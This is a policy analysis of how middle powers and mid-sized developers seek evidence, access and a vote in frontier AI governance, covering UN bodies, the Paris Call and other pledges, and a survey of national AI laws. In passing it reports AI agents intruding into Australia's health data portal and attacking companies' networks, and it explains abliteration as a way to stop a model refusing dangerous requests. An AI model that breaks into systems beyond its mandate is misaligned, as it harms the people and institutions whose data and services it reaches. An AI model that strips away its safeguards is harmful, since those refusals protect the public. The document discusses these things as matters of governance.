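The Security Council has more legal power than any other UN body and gives smaller states less control. Any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a binding decision. On 23 September it held its first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council to concentrate on sharing best practices and not to create a global regulatory scheme, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. While that remains American policy, the other members can use the Council to hold hearings on frontier AI but not to regulate it.

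Hearings are still useful to states without an AI laboratory. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that DR Congo's foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that developing countries should not merely receive standards others had written. The experts' proposals were largely about evidence. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, and Amodei wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models themselves.

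The OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's health data portal, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed on the day of the meeting, shows why such reports matter. A government that receives prompt reports of similar intrusions elsewhere can close the same weakness in its own systems without needing a vote on how fast OpenAI trains models.

The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to supply evidence. Bengio co-chairs the panel, whose September brief covered the July accident at OpenAI. Poorer states get the same brief as rich ones, free of charge. But the panel is only advisory and can't order a company to hand over a model or its test records, so it depends on what developers and governments choose to share.

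The General Assembly also set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Hashmi, 2025, *At United Nations, Pakistan Pushes For UN Charter's Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence*). Every member state can take part, which suits governments that want a seat. The second round is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Dialogue is for discussing rules, and states can ignore outcomes they dislike.

China has built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China first proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026)). The founders include Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Russia. President Xi called it an answer to the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the same conference that every nation needs a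 seat at the table (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

The value of membership in the Shanghai organisation depends on its voting rules. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent body committed to "joint contribution for shared benefit", but doesn't explain how members will vote. If votes depend on financial contributions, China would probably be in the position of the largest firm in the example. If each member has one vote, the other 28 could outvote China, which would have good reason to keep decisions about DeepSeek or Moonshot away from the organisation.

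China's immediate offer is practical help. Xi announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Such offers can attract governments without tying them to one side. For example, President Tokayev of Kazakhstan praised the new organisation in July and signed the Call for Control in September.

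The United States and China have meanwhile kept the most sensitive evidence between themselves. Before Presidents Trump and Xi met on 24 September, their officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The system could benefit everyone by preventing a dangerous misunderstanding, but other states would have no right to the notifications, even if AI agents had attacked their networks.

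### The June cut-off and the search for guarantees

Requests for access became urgent when an American order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came days before the G7 summit in Evian, France. Macron welcomed the sign that American officials took the danger seriously but called the response "strictly nationalist". SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that he strongly urged the United States not to keep the best models to itself. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

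Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could switch it off at any moment. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that a company gains $10 million a year from an American model and would gain $8 million from an open-weight model on its own servers. A sudden cut-off would cost it $20 million. If p is the yearly chance of a cut-off, in millions of dollars:

expected value of the American model = 10 − 20p

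The American model is the better choice only if p is below 10%. At 15%, its expected value is $7 million, so the company chooses the open model. A guarantee that lowered p to 2% would raise that value to $9.6 million, and the company would choose the American model instead. American developers therefore have a commercial interest in guarantees, but the government would have to provide them, and it has other concerns.

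The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to restore some access. According to Japan Today, the partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to build better cyber defences. Macron expected progress within weeks. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, argued that both sides would benefit from Europe using the best models because their financial systems are connected.

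A scheme like this offers access but no vote, since the American government would presumably decide whom to trust and could change its mind. It would also help only some users. A French bank defending its network fits the scheme much better than a French start-up that wants to build a product on Mythos. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea attended parts of the summit as guests, but that doesn't guarantee they will become partners.

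India sought its own assurance a week later, at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative for AI supply chains without China. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said that American officials had told his delegation that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'* (Seth, 2026) reports that Krishnan also said Washington was considering an internal review of models before their release. The assurance covers only technology that India already has, so Washington could honor it and still refuse India the next model. Krishnan described it as an understanding, which is weaker than a treaty or a contract.

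A stronger promise could conflict with safety. If a model turned out to help people make biological weapons, its developer ought to withdraw it everywhere, whatever anyone had promised India. A sensible guarantee would forbid cut-offs by nationality but allow safety withdrawals that apply equally to customers at home and abroad. Partners would also need to see the evidence, or a government could call any embargo a safety measure. In June, Anthropic disputed that the American government's security concern justified the order, and a right to see the evidence would have let France or India judge who was correct.

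Access can also matter most in an emergency. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted. He concluded, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, that the greater danger is inequality in AI between attackers and defenders, large companies and the rest, or strong states and the rest. His example supports giving defenders wide access to strong models, but it is a weaker argument for publishing every model's weights, since attackers could download them too.

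### Building a model together

Countries that don't trust a promise of access could build their own model, which nobody else can withdraw. The idea of sharing access through an international body predates the cut-off. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) listed support for access to frontier systems among the tasks such bodies might perform.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed plan in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They argue that a middle-sized economy will become dependent if it relies on American or Chinese models, and weak if it avoids them and falls behind. They propose that such countries pool computing, researchers and data. They find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

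By their figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. At the rate in the EU's worked example, 79,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, three times California's threshold, so a joint training run at that scale was already technically possible. Staying at the frontier is much harder. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, though they warn that such projections are unreliable. Ten equal partners would each pay about $2 billion for the cluster alone, considerably more than Canada's C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere.

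The plan offers members guaranteed, cheap access and more weight in negotiations over global rules. It suggests dividing the benefits through licensing rights that are either equal or grow with each member's contribution, and it cites CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as a model for calibrated contributions. Equal access should be easier to agree on than equal votes, because a vote for Portugal on the next training run could cost Germany billions, while Portugal's access would take almost nothing away from Germany. Training costs the same however many countries use the model, and each country can pay for its own use afterwards.

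A joint project would itself be a frontier developer, with the same risks and safety obligations as any other. Abecassis and colleagues make responsible development one of its goals and expect that to attract researchers. They may be right, but the project would also add a competitor to the race, and its members would be under pressure to show results for their money.

*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), proposes a looser arrangement. Members would first seek guaranteed access, then pool research and computing. Other middle powers could use the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are large public computing centres, in return for money and access to their own machines. The club would leave regulation until later because, the article argues, most middle powers aren't interested in it. Canada and Australia signed the Call for Control, which partly contradicts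 this, but Japan and India, the two countries the article names as preferring innovation to rules, did not.

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, made a version of the case at the G7 lunch, which the heads of Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Sakana also attended. He said the group should produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable, meaning that democracies should displace China from second place. Cohere would be an obvious candidate for the money, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because an ally with a strong model of its own has less to fear from being cut off.

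The Blueprint suits companies like Cohere less well. It describes national champions as expensive and behind the frontier, and would have member countries' companies adapt the shared model and build applications. But investors have just funded Mistral to train its own model. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, avoid some of this conflict by recommending smaller joint projects on problems with good data, where each participant gains more than it gives up by cooperating. Such projects would do little to replace Mythos, but they are easier to start.

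### Whether to ask for a vote at all

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that governments and safety campaigners in middle powers are wasting their influence by trying to affect how American and Chinese companies develop AI. His reasons are practical. If a European rule became very burdensome, the companies could enlist the American government against it. The UN can't act on an issue when a great power objects. Pressure through market access worked best when AI was a technical matter that few politicians followed, which is no longer the case. A country that uses up its bargaining power on a global cause also has less left for its own needs.

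He thinks these countries should instead prepare for AI by improving their defences against misuse and planning for jobs and tax revenue that may move abroad. He accepts that they might influence development after all if this made them strong enough.

The American response in September supports Leicht's argument about votes. Twenty countries and the European Commission asked for an institution, and the White House rejected global governance two days later. But the signatories gave up little by asking, so they can't have used up much influence. His argument is also weaker against the other two requests, for evidence and access. A ministry that wants to protect hospitals from AI agents needs reports of what those agents have done elsewhere, and probably a strong model to test its own defences. His national resilience programme therefore depends on evidence and access that other countries control.

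People who want a coalition of middle powers make much the same diagnosis. At a meeting of policy specialists in Ottawa in June, one adviser said that nothing would happen if Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called for a pause, because Canada lacked the right "chips" to bargain with. The adviser said middle powers should combine to get some. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* also reports an advocate's account of employees at frontier laboratories who don't trust the American government and want middle powers to step in. Carney had reportedly agreed at the G7 that the United States could lead a coalition. An American-led coalition would be easier to assemble, but an American government order had just cut off its members.

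Chatham House treats the choice as one of strategy and describes what each of its four routes costs.

| Route | Example | What the country can gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML | Something to trade for long-term access | Heavy investment in a niche that may lose its value |
| Align | The UAE, first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre project | Early access and infrastructure | Dependence on one power's priorities |
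| Share | The EU | Joint bargaining and cheaper computing | Slow agreement among members |
| Hedge | Japan and Singapore | The ability to change suppliers | Complex systems and suspicion from all sides |

Only the countries that pool their resources get much closer to a vote. The others improve their access or reduce the damage from losing it. For countries that align with a stronger partner, Chatham House recommends written terms that specify when that partner may suspend access. Anthropic's foreign customers lacked such terms in June.

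Countries can pursue more than one route. The UAE has tied itself to American technology and Singapore buys from several suppliers, but both signed the Call for Control. A state can take the access it can negotiate now and still support a UN institution that may take ten years to build.

### Which return each group puts first

France and India put access first. Both have companies that rely on American models today, and an interruption would hurt them long before a new institution could meet. India also wants the freedom to train its own models, which may be why it values an American assurance more than a common standard that could one day cover Sarvam.

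The signatories of the Call ask first for evidence from tests, independent evaluators and accident reports. This is probably also the easiest return to obtain. Amodei has already offered outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic, and sharing a summary of their findings with Kenya would cost the company very little. The hard part would be protecting trade secrets and details that could help an attacker.

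Barbados, South Africa and DR Congo want a vote before anything else. Where each state has one vote, countries with little money or computing power get their influence mainly from their numbers. This is the least likely of the three requests to succeed soon, because the countries that would have to obey the result of a vote have the most reason to refuse the request.

Developers' interests differ from those of their governments. Sakana needs access to other companies' models because its product runs on them. Mistral and Cohere sell independence from foreign suppliers, and the June cut-off strengthened their sales pitch. A reliable American guarantee would help most French and Canadian businesses but remove one of the best reasons to buy from Mistral or Cohere.

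## The pledges they signed and what they did afterwards

On 9 November 2026, Mistral, Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration produced at a meeting that President Macron had convened. Six weeks earlier, Mistral's Arthur Mensch had told CNBC that the American debate about slowing down was a cover for negligence. Cohere had previously called Amodei's proposal a cartel.

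It was the third set of voluntary promises by mid-sized or emerging-economy developers since 2024. Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but the underlying duties are legally binding.

| Pledge | Mid-sized and emerging-economy signatories | Main promises | Legal penalty in the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Mistral, Cohere, Naver, Samsung, G42, TII, Zhipu AI | Publish a safety framework, define intolerable risk, hold back a model that exceeds it | None |
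| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February 2026 | Cohere, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani AI, Soket | Share data on how people use AI, test models across languages and cultures | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Disclose risks, support outside evaluation, be able to shut models down | None |

### The promise to stop, made in Seoul

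Britain and South Korea obtained the Seoul commitments from 16 companies. Eight of them had already agreed in November 2023 to give deeper access to their models before release. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* describes the earlier group as Western-centric and names Mistral and TII among the newcomers. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* adds Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. More Chinese companies had joined by February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

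Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it assesses the risks of its models and when it would consider a severe risk "intolerable". If safeguards could not keep the risk below that level, the company would not develop or release the model. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* presents this as a commitment by leading companies "including from China and the UAE". More than two years before Amodei called for a slowdown, Mistral had therefore accepted that it might have to stop work on a model.

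But each company sets its own limit. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure by 10 percentage points. A developer with a limit of 5 points would have to hold the model back, while one with a limit of 50 could publish the weights, and both would have kept their promise. The more careful developer would lose sales to the other, so it would have a reason to choose a higher limit next time.

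The signatories were expected to share their work before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, as MLex reported that week. Meeting that deadline would show that a company had written a framework, but readers would also need to know where the company had set the limit, who measures its models against it, and what the company does when a model comes close. The refusal rate that Mistral advertises for Large 4 doesn't provide any of this information.

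### What the Indian developers agreed to

The next pledge with a large group of such signatories came from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces how the summit series moved from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to the practical effects of AI at New Delhi. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) finds that safety was not a core theme there. This helped make the summit's general declaration easy to sign, and 92 countries had signed it by March, according to the South Centre.

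The companies made two commitments. The first is to provide anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, which IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* describes as evidence for policymakers. The second concerns testing how well models work in different languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Cohere, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket among the signatories, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

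Usage data can help a labour ministry plan for lost jobs, but collecting it does little to prevent an accident or an attack. The language tests are closer to a safety obligation. If a model refused 97% of dangerous requests in English but only 80% in Hindi, it would comply with 30 of every 1,000 such requests in English and 200 in Hindi. An evaluator who tested only in English would miss the higher rate in Hindi.

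Sarvam would need to test its models in Indian languages even without the commitment, because it sells models for those languages. The commitment probably costs an American laboratory more, since it has to find evaluators for dozens of languages that bring in little revenue. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the commitments voluntary when he announced them, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Companies are to report their progress through channels such as the voluntary reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

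Neither commitment would delay a model. This matches what the Indian government said seven months later, when it accepted reporting duties but refused a pause.

### Why signing the EU code matters less

Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice, which covers safety, transparency and copyright. The European Commission published a list of signatories in August 2025, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025). Signing the Code is weaker evidence of a company's intentions than signing in Seoul or Paris, because a provider that refuses still has the legal duties and has to show in some other way that it meets them.

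Mistral's largest models probably exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the company already had to assess their dangers and report serious incidents before it promised anything in Paris. Much of what it accepted in November therefore required nothing extra of it. The same may be true of Cohere if its models cross the threshold.

The possible fines give companies some reason to carry out these duties. At sales of about $400 million, 3% of Mistral's turnover would be $12 million, so the higher alternative maximum of €15 million would apply. If Mistral could save €1 million by skipping the required work on a model, and expected the full fine if caught, skipping it would pay only if the chance of being caught was below about 7%. A smaller expected fine would raise that threshold.

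A company's estimate of that chance depends on how willing the Commission is to act. *Attachez vos ceintures*, by the French AI safety group CeSIA, asks whether the Commission will use its powers at all. CeSIA and six other European organisations wrote to the Commission's president on 9 July, with the support of Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament.

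### Who signed in Paris

Governments have published different lists of who signed the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but leaves out Sakana AI.

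The Canadian list is probably right. The French presidency counted six state signatories and said that leaders from eight other countries had attended, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken* (2026). Those eight countries and France are the nine states on the Dutch list, so whoever compiled it seems to have counted everyone at the meeting. Japan declined to sign. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said it was too early to prejudge any particular approach, as the Japanese technology site ASCII reports. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) says that the prime minister joined the discussion but doesn't mention a signature. Stanciuc also counts six states and ten companies, including Sakana. Other governments and companies can still join.

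Six of the ten companies are mid-sized or smaller: Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Sakana, the Italian developer Domyn and the British AI video company Synthesia. The others are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

No Indian, Chinese, South Korean or Gulf developer appears on either list, though Zhipu, Naver, Samsung, G42 and TII had all signed in Seoul. Their governments' absence from Paris may partly explain this, but it can't fully explain it, since Sakana signed even though Japan did not. Z.ai's absence matters most for safety because its open-weight models are about as strong as Mistral's, and a customer who finds Mistral's safeguards inconvenient can download one of Z.ai's models instead.

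### What the Paris signatories committed to

The Call has three parts: a common framework for evaluating models, responsibilities for each group of signatories, and arrangements for sharing information about incidents. The wording of each part determines how much the promises could cost.

The pledge's specific duties for companies apply to "developers of frontier models", a term the signatories did not define. Mistral has told the public that it is close to the frontier, so it could hardly claim to fall outside the group. Black Forest Labs could argue that a 5.6-billion-parameter image model is nowhere near the frontier. Some companies may therefore have accepted duties they don't expect to perform for years.

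Developers promise without qualification to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The promise doesn't cover risks they haven't found. Suppose two developers have models with the same hidden flaw. One spends €500,000 on testing, finds the flaw and has to disclose it. The other saves the money, has no known flaw to disclose, and looks safer to a buyer who compares the two reports.

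Independent evaluation could expose the second developer, but the promise to support it is weaker. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in ways consistent with their existing practices and arrangements. Proportionality is reasonable, since a small translation model doesn't need a six-month audit, but the Call doesn't specify who judges what is proportionate. If the developer does, it can decide that two weeks of limited access is enough. A company that has never let in an outside evaluator could also cite its existing arrangements as a reason to change little.

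Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* describes the dispute behind this wording. Researchers say they need deep access to audit a model properly, while companies say too much openness would expose sensitive data and weaknesses. For now, according to the newspaper, developers keep operational control of oversight.

Developers also commit to having mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, including during training and internal use. This covers only operations "within their control", which leaves out copies of an open-weight model that customers run on their own machines.

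The clause on removed safeguards concerns open-weight models most directly. It mentions abliteration, which edits a model's parameters so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can try it without the developer's knowledge. Developers "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety. They don't commit to making safeguards harder to remove, or to testing models with the safeguards removed, which would show what an attacker could get.

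Open-weight developers therefore benefited from the wording. They can comply with the shutdown clause by controlling their own servers, and the clause about copies held by others requires no particular action. A stricter version might have included a commitment to delay publishing a model's weights until evaluators had tested it without safeguards. Mistral, Cohere and Black Forest Labs would have had much more reason to refuse that.

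In a broader commitment, all signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. For Mistral, this mostly repeats EU law. A company based in a country without such standards has nothing to comply with until its government adopts some.

The published texts also differ slightly. The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word. Even in the versions that include it, verification appears only in the introduction, and no signatory takes on a specific duty to let others verify its conduct.

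### How Mistral could reject a slowdown and sign

The Paris Call does not limit how fast a company may improve its models. It presents AI development as a source of economic and scientific progress that governments should encourage. Mensch could therefore sign it without withdrawing anything he had said in September, when he proposed containment, monitoring and continuous checks instead of a slowdown.

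| Cost | Mistral's earlier position | What it accepted in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Supported continuous checks in September | Support for outside evaluation, where proportionate |
| Disclosure | Promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework | Publication of capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Shutdown | Said in October that operators can disconnect AI systems | Mechanisms to stop models it controls |
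| Holding back a dangerous model | Promised in Seoul, above a limit it sets itself | The ability to pause, with no stated point at which it must |
| Slower development in general | Refused in September | Nothing |

By the earlier estimates, the testing and disclosure that Mistral accepted would cost about 1% of its revenue, and the law already requires part of that work. A general slowdown could mean Mistral takes much longer to catch up with the American leaders. A company can accept testing and disclosure but refuse a slowdown without contradicting itself.

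In practice the two costs are harder to separate, because testing a finished model delays its release. The qualifications in the evaluation clause help Mistral because they let it choose a shorter test or run one while training continues. A law that fixed a minimum testing period before release would remove that choice, and so would better show how far Mistral's support for evaluation goes.

Signing also had advantages for Mistral that had little to do with safety. The host was the president of its home country, whose state investment bank had just invested in the company. Refusing would have left Mistral outside an agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had joined, and its customers in banks and ministries might have asked why. Because the promises required little of Mistral and refusing would have been awkward, the signature alone is weak evidence of how much the company worries about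 the risks.

It has kept to the same division since then. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reports that on 13 November, four days after signing, Mensch told the leaders of the 27 EU countries in Dublin that Europe needed speed, funding and close coordination to lead the AI race. On 3 December the company joined ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker, in a plan to build European computing capacity for advanced models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

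None of this breaks the Paris Call, which does not limit how many chips companies can buy. Macron, who convened the Call, said at the December event that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that "we want to win this race".

Mistral's next large model release will make it easier to judge whether the company keeps its promises. An outside report published at the same time, with details of the evaluators' access, would be good evidence that it had kept them. A list of Mistral's own benchmark scores would satisfy part of the disclosure clause but give readers much less information.

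### Whether the Call needs teeth

Critics of the Call mostly agree with its aims. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said he had no objection to anything in the statement. But he argues in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that voluntary promises have failed before and will fail again without regulators to follow them up. Diario Huarpe notes that the Call has no sanctions or compulsory deadlines, and that no international authority can order a company to suspend a model. BetaKit says it is unclear how effective the commitments can be without the United States and China.

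CeSIA also said that the Call has no means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc, whose report notes that the signatories agreed no shared limits on risk. The group had made a similar complaint after New Delhi. Its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* argues that companies will abandon, bypass or ignore voluntary principles. CeSIA wants an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which writes safety standards for nuclear power and sends inspectors. Such a body could set common limits and check whether developers stay within them, which would address the main weakness of the Seoul commitments. It would need the consent of the United States and China, neither of which has signed the voluntary text.

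ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the French presidency presents the Call as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That is hard to reconcile with Seoul, where 16 companies made commitments in 2024 that the British government also called a first. In the Call, however, states, companies and civil-society groups sign the same text, which sets duties for each. The signatories include Bengio's organisation LawZero and the French group SaferAI. Bengio had also backed CeSIA's letter on enforcing the AI Act, so he evidently sees voluntary promises and binding rules as compatible.

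Some of the Call's promises could work without penalties. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to collect them in a public repository. If adopting the format costs a developer €20,000 and reusing other people's tests saves it €100,000, it will join out of self-interest once enough others do.

Incident reporting doesn't have this advantage. A company that reports its own accident is embarrassed and may lose customers, while the benefit goes mainly to others who can fix the same weakness. The signatories nevertheless used softer language here. They recognised the value of sharing information on serious incidents and agreed to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

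The Call comes closest to enforcement in the governments' promise to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. An engineer who saw an employer hide a failed safety test could report it, so officials would not have to rely on the company to disclose it. The officials would still need legal power to demand the test results or stop the release.

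## What their governments have put into law

Outside the EU, hardly any of these governments have given officials the power to demand a developer's test results or stop a release. Schwab and colleagues looked for such powers and the corresponding duties in the rules of twenty middle powers, counting the EU as one. Eleven have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

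### How the survey works

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They kept 101 laws, bills, guidelines and strategies that either define general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or respond to its particular risks. They then divided each document into provisions, usually one per section, and recorded who has to do what and whether the text is legally binding. The provisions had to fall into at least one of four areas:

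- assessing risks that could disrupt a whole sector or society
- testing what a model does, or checking claims about it
- prohibitions, and arrangements for noticing when someone breaks them
- reporting serious incidents

When a completed search found nothing in one of these areas, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding. Most inventories of AI policy leave a blank in such cases, so a reader can't tell a country with no rule from a country that nobody checked. The survey contains 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. South Africa has a confirmed absence in all four areas because its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 and had nothing else that qualified.

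The counts measure how much governments have written, not how strict the laws are. A section that binds every developer in Europe counts once, the same as a section in which a government asks a ministry to keep a list of risks.

### Who has to do what

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas according to the paper's abstract, but fifteen according to its conclusion. The difference is probably due to Taiwan, which has an evaluation provision in the summary table but not in the text.

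Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies and bills. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, together more than half, and ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

Testing has even less legal force. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, only six are binding. Four of those require someone to evaluate something, and two apply to the model's developer. One is the EU's duty to test models with systemic risk by attacking them. The other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, although according to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU binds developers in this way. Most of the provisions (90 of 136) let organisations assess themselves, 30 allow for an independent third party, and some allow both. Even the EU doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators.

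Ten jurisdictions have no incident-reporting duty of their own, and outside the EU no provider of a general-purpose model is legally required to report serious AI incidents.

Most enforceable duties fall on organisations that governments already supervised. Britain's twelve binding provisions are all in its laws on online safety and on crime and policing, and none imposes a duty on providers of general-purpose models. India requires online platforms to report certain illegal material or lose their legal protection for what users post. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects the institutions it licenses to arrange yearly cybersecurity reviews of their AI suppliers. Its guidance isn't formally law, but a bank that ignored it would put its licence at risk.

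This approach is quick because the regulator already knows the firms and has power over them. But a bank can only stop using a dangerous model, since it can't retrain one. Its reporting duties also predate AI. Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI failure may not have to be reported if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

It also moves the cost of safety to the countries that use AI. Suppose 200 banks each spend $50,000 a year reviewing the same three foreign models. Together they spend $10 million, and the developers spend almost nothing. If the developers instead spent $2 million evaluating each model, the total would be $6 million, and the evaluations would serve every other customer too. The banks would still have to check how they use the models, but they could skip much of the duplicated work.

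### How far to trust the figures

The survey is a working paper that covers what the rules say, not whether anyone files the reports or acts on them. It includes expert interviews on only three countries, one of which is Japan. Japan has no binding law in the survey, but the expert said that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Counting binding provisions therefore makes Japan look more permissive than it probably is.

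The sample was not random, and the researchers left out defence and national security. They based their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They used AI-assisted translation, with checks, for Korean, Arabic, Hebrew and German texts. These limits probably don't overturn the main finding, because the gap between 136 evaluation provisions and two that bind developers is too large for a few coding errors to explain.

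### South Korea

Apart from the EU's, South Korea's Act is the only law in the survey that bases duties on a property of the model itself. It has been in force since January 2026, with most penalties on hold. Its five binding provisions on risk assessment apply to "AI business operators", which include developers and companies that use AI in their services. The Act doesn't name biological weapons or loss of control among the risks operators must assess, and it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. A draft notice for operators of the largest models was out for consultation in the summer and may partly fill that gap.

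Korean developers already have to label AI-generated content. The safety duties have cost them nothing so far, because the government believed in January that no model anywhere met the conditions for those duties. ZDNet Korea reports that Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister for science, described them as a precaution against "superintelligence-level" AI and promised that Korea would not be the first country to apply regulation. Many companies are still unsure what the Act requires of them. In November, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee said it remained unclear who has which duties, according to ZDNet Korea.

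The cost could reach a domestic developer if the government gets the model it wants. The news aggregator HeadTopics reports that on 6 November the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, discussed building a Korean frontier model 10 to 20 times the size of the current state-backed ones. A current model with 20 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A successor with ten times as many of each would take 1.2 × 10^26, just above Korea's compute threshold and well above the EU's lower one. A Korean developer that sells in Europe may therefore have to pay for safety testing under European law before Korean law requires it. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that people in the Korean industry expect the EU's rules to have little effect at home but think exporters must prepare.

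### Brazil

Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, would require providers to assess risks, evaluate their systems and report serious incidents, but would let a regulator set the reporting deadline. The Senate passed it, and the Chamber of Deputies received it in March 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, delayed the vote until he had talked to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By July, Congress had put it off until after the elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*).

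On 5 November the bill was still waiting for a committee opinion, with no date for a vote, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). If the Chamber changes the text, it goes back to the Senate. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, which would be the end of 2028 even if it were published on 1 January 2027.

A Brazilian company that trained its own model would have to bear these costs. It would also have to pay for copyrighted training material, although under the bill the payment should reflect the developer's size. The Rio Times reports that it isn't settled whether the bill applies to American developers. If it doesn't, it would put Brazilian developers at a disadvantage, because they would pay for testing that their largest competitors could skip.

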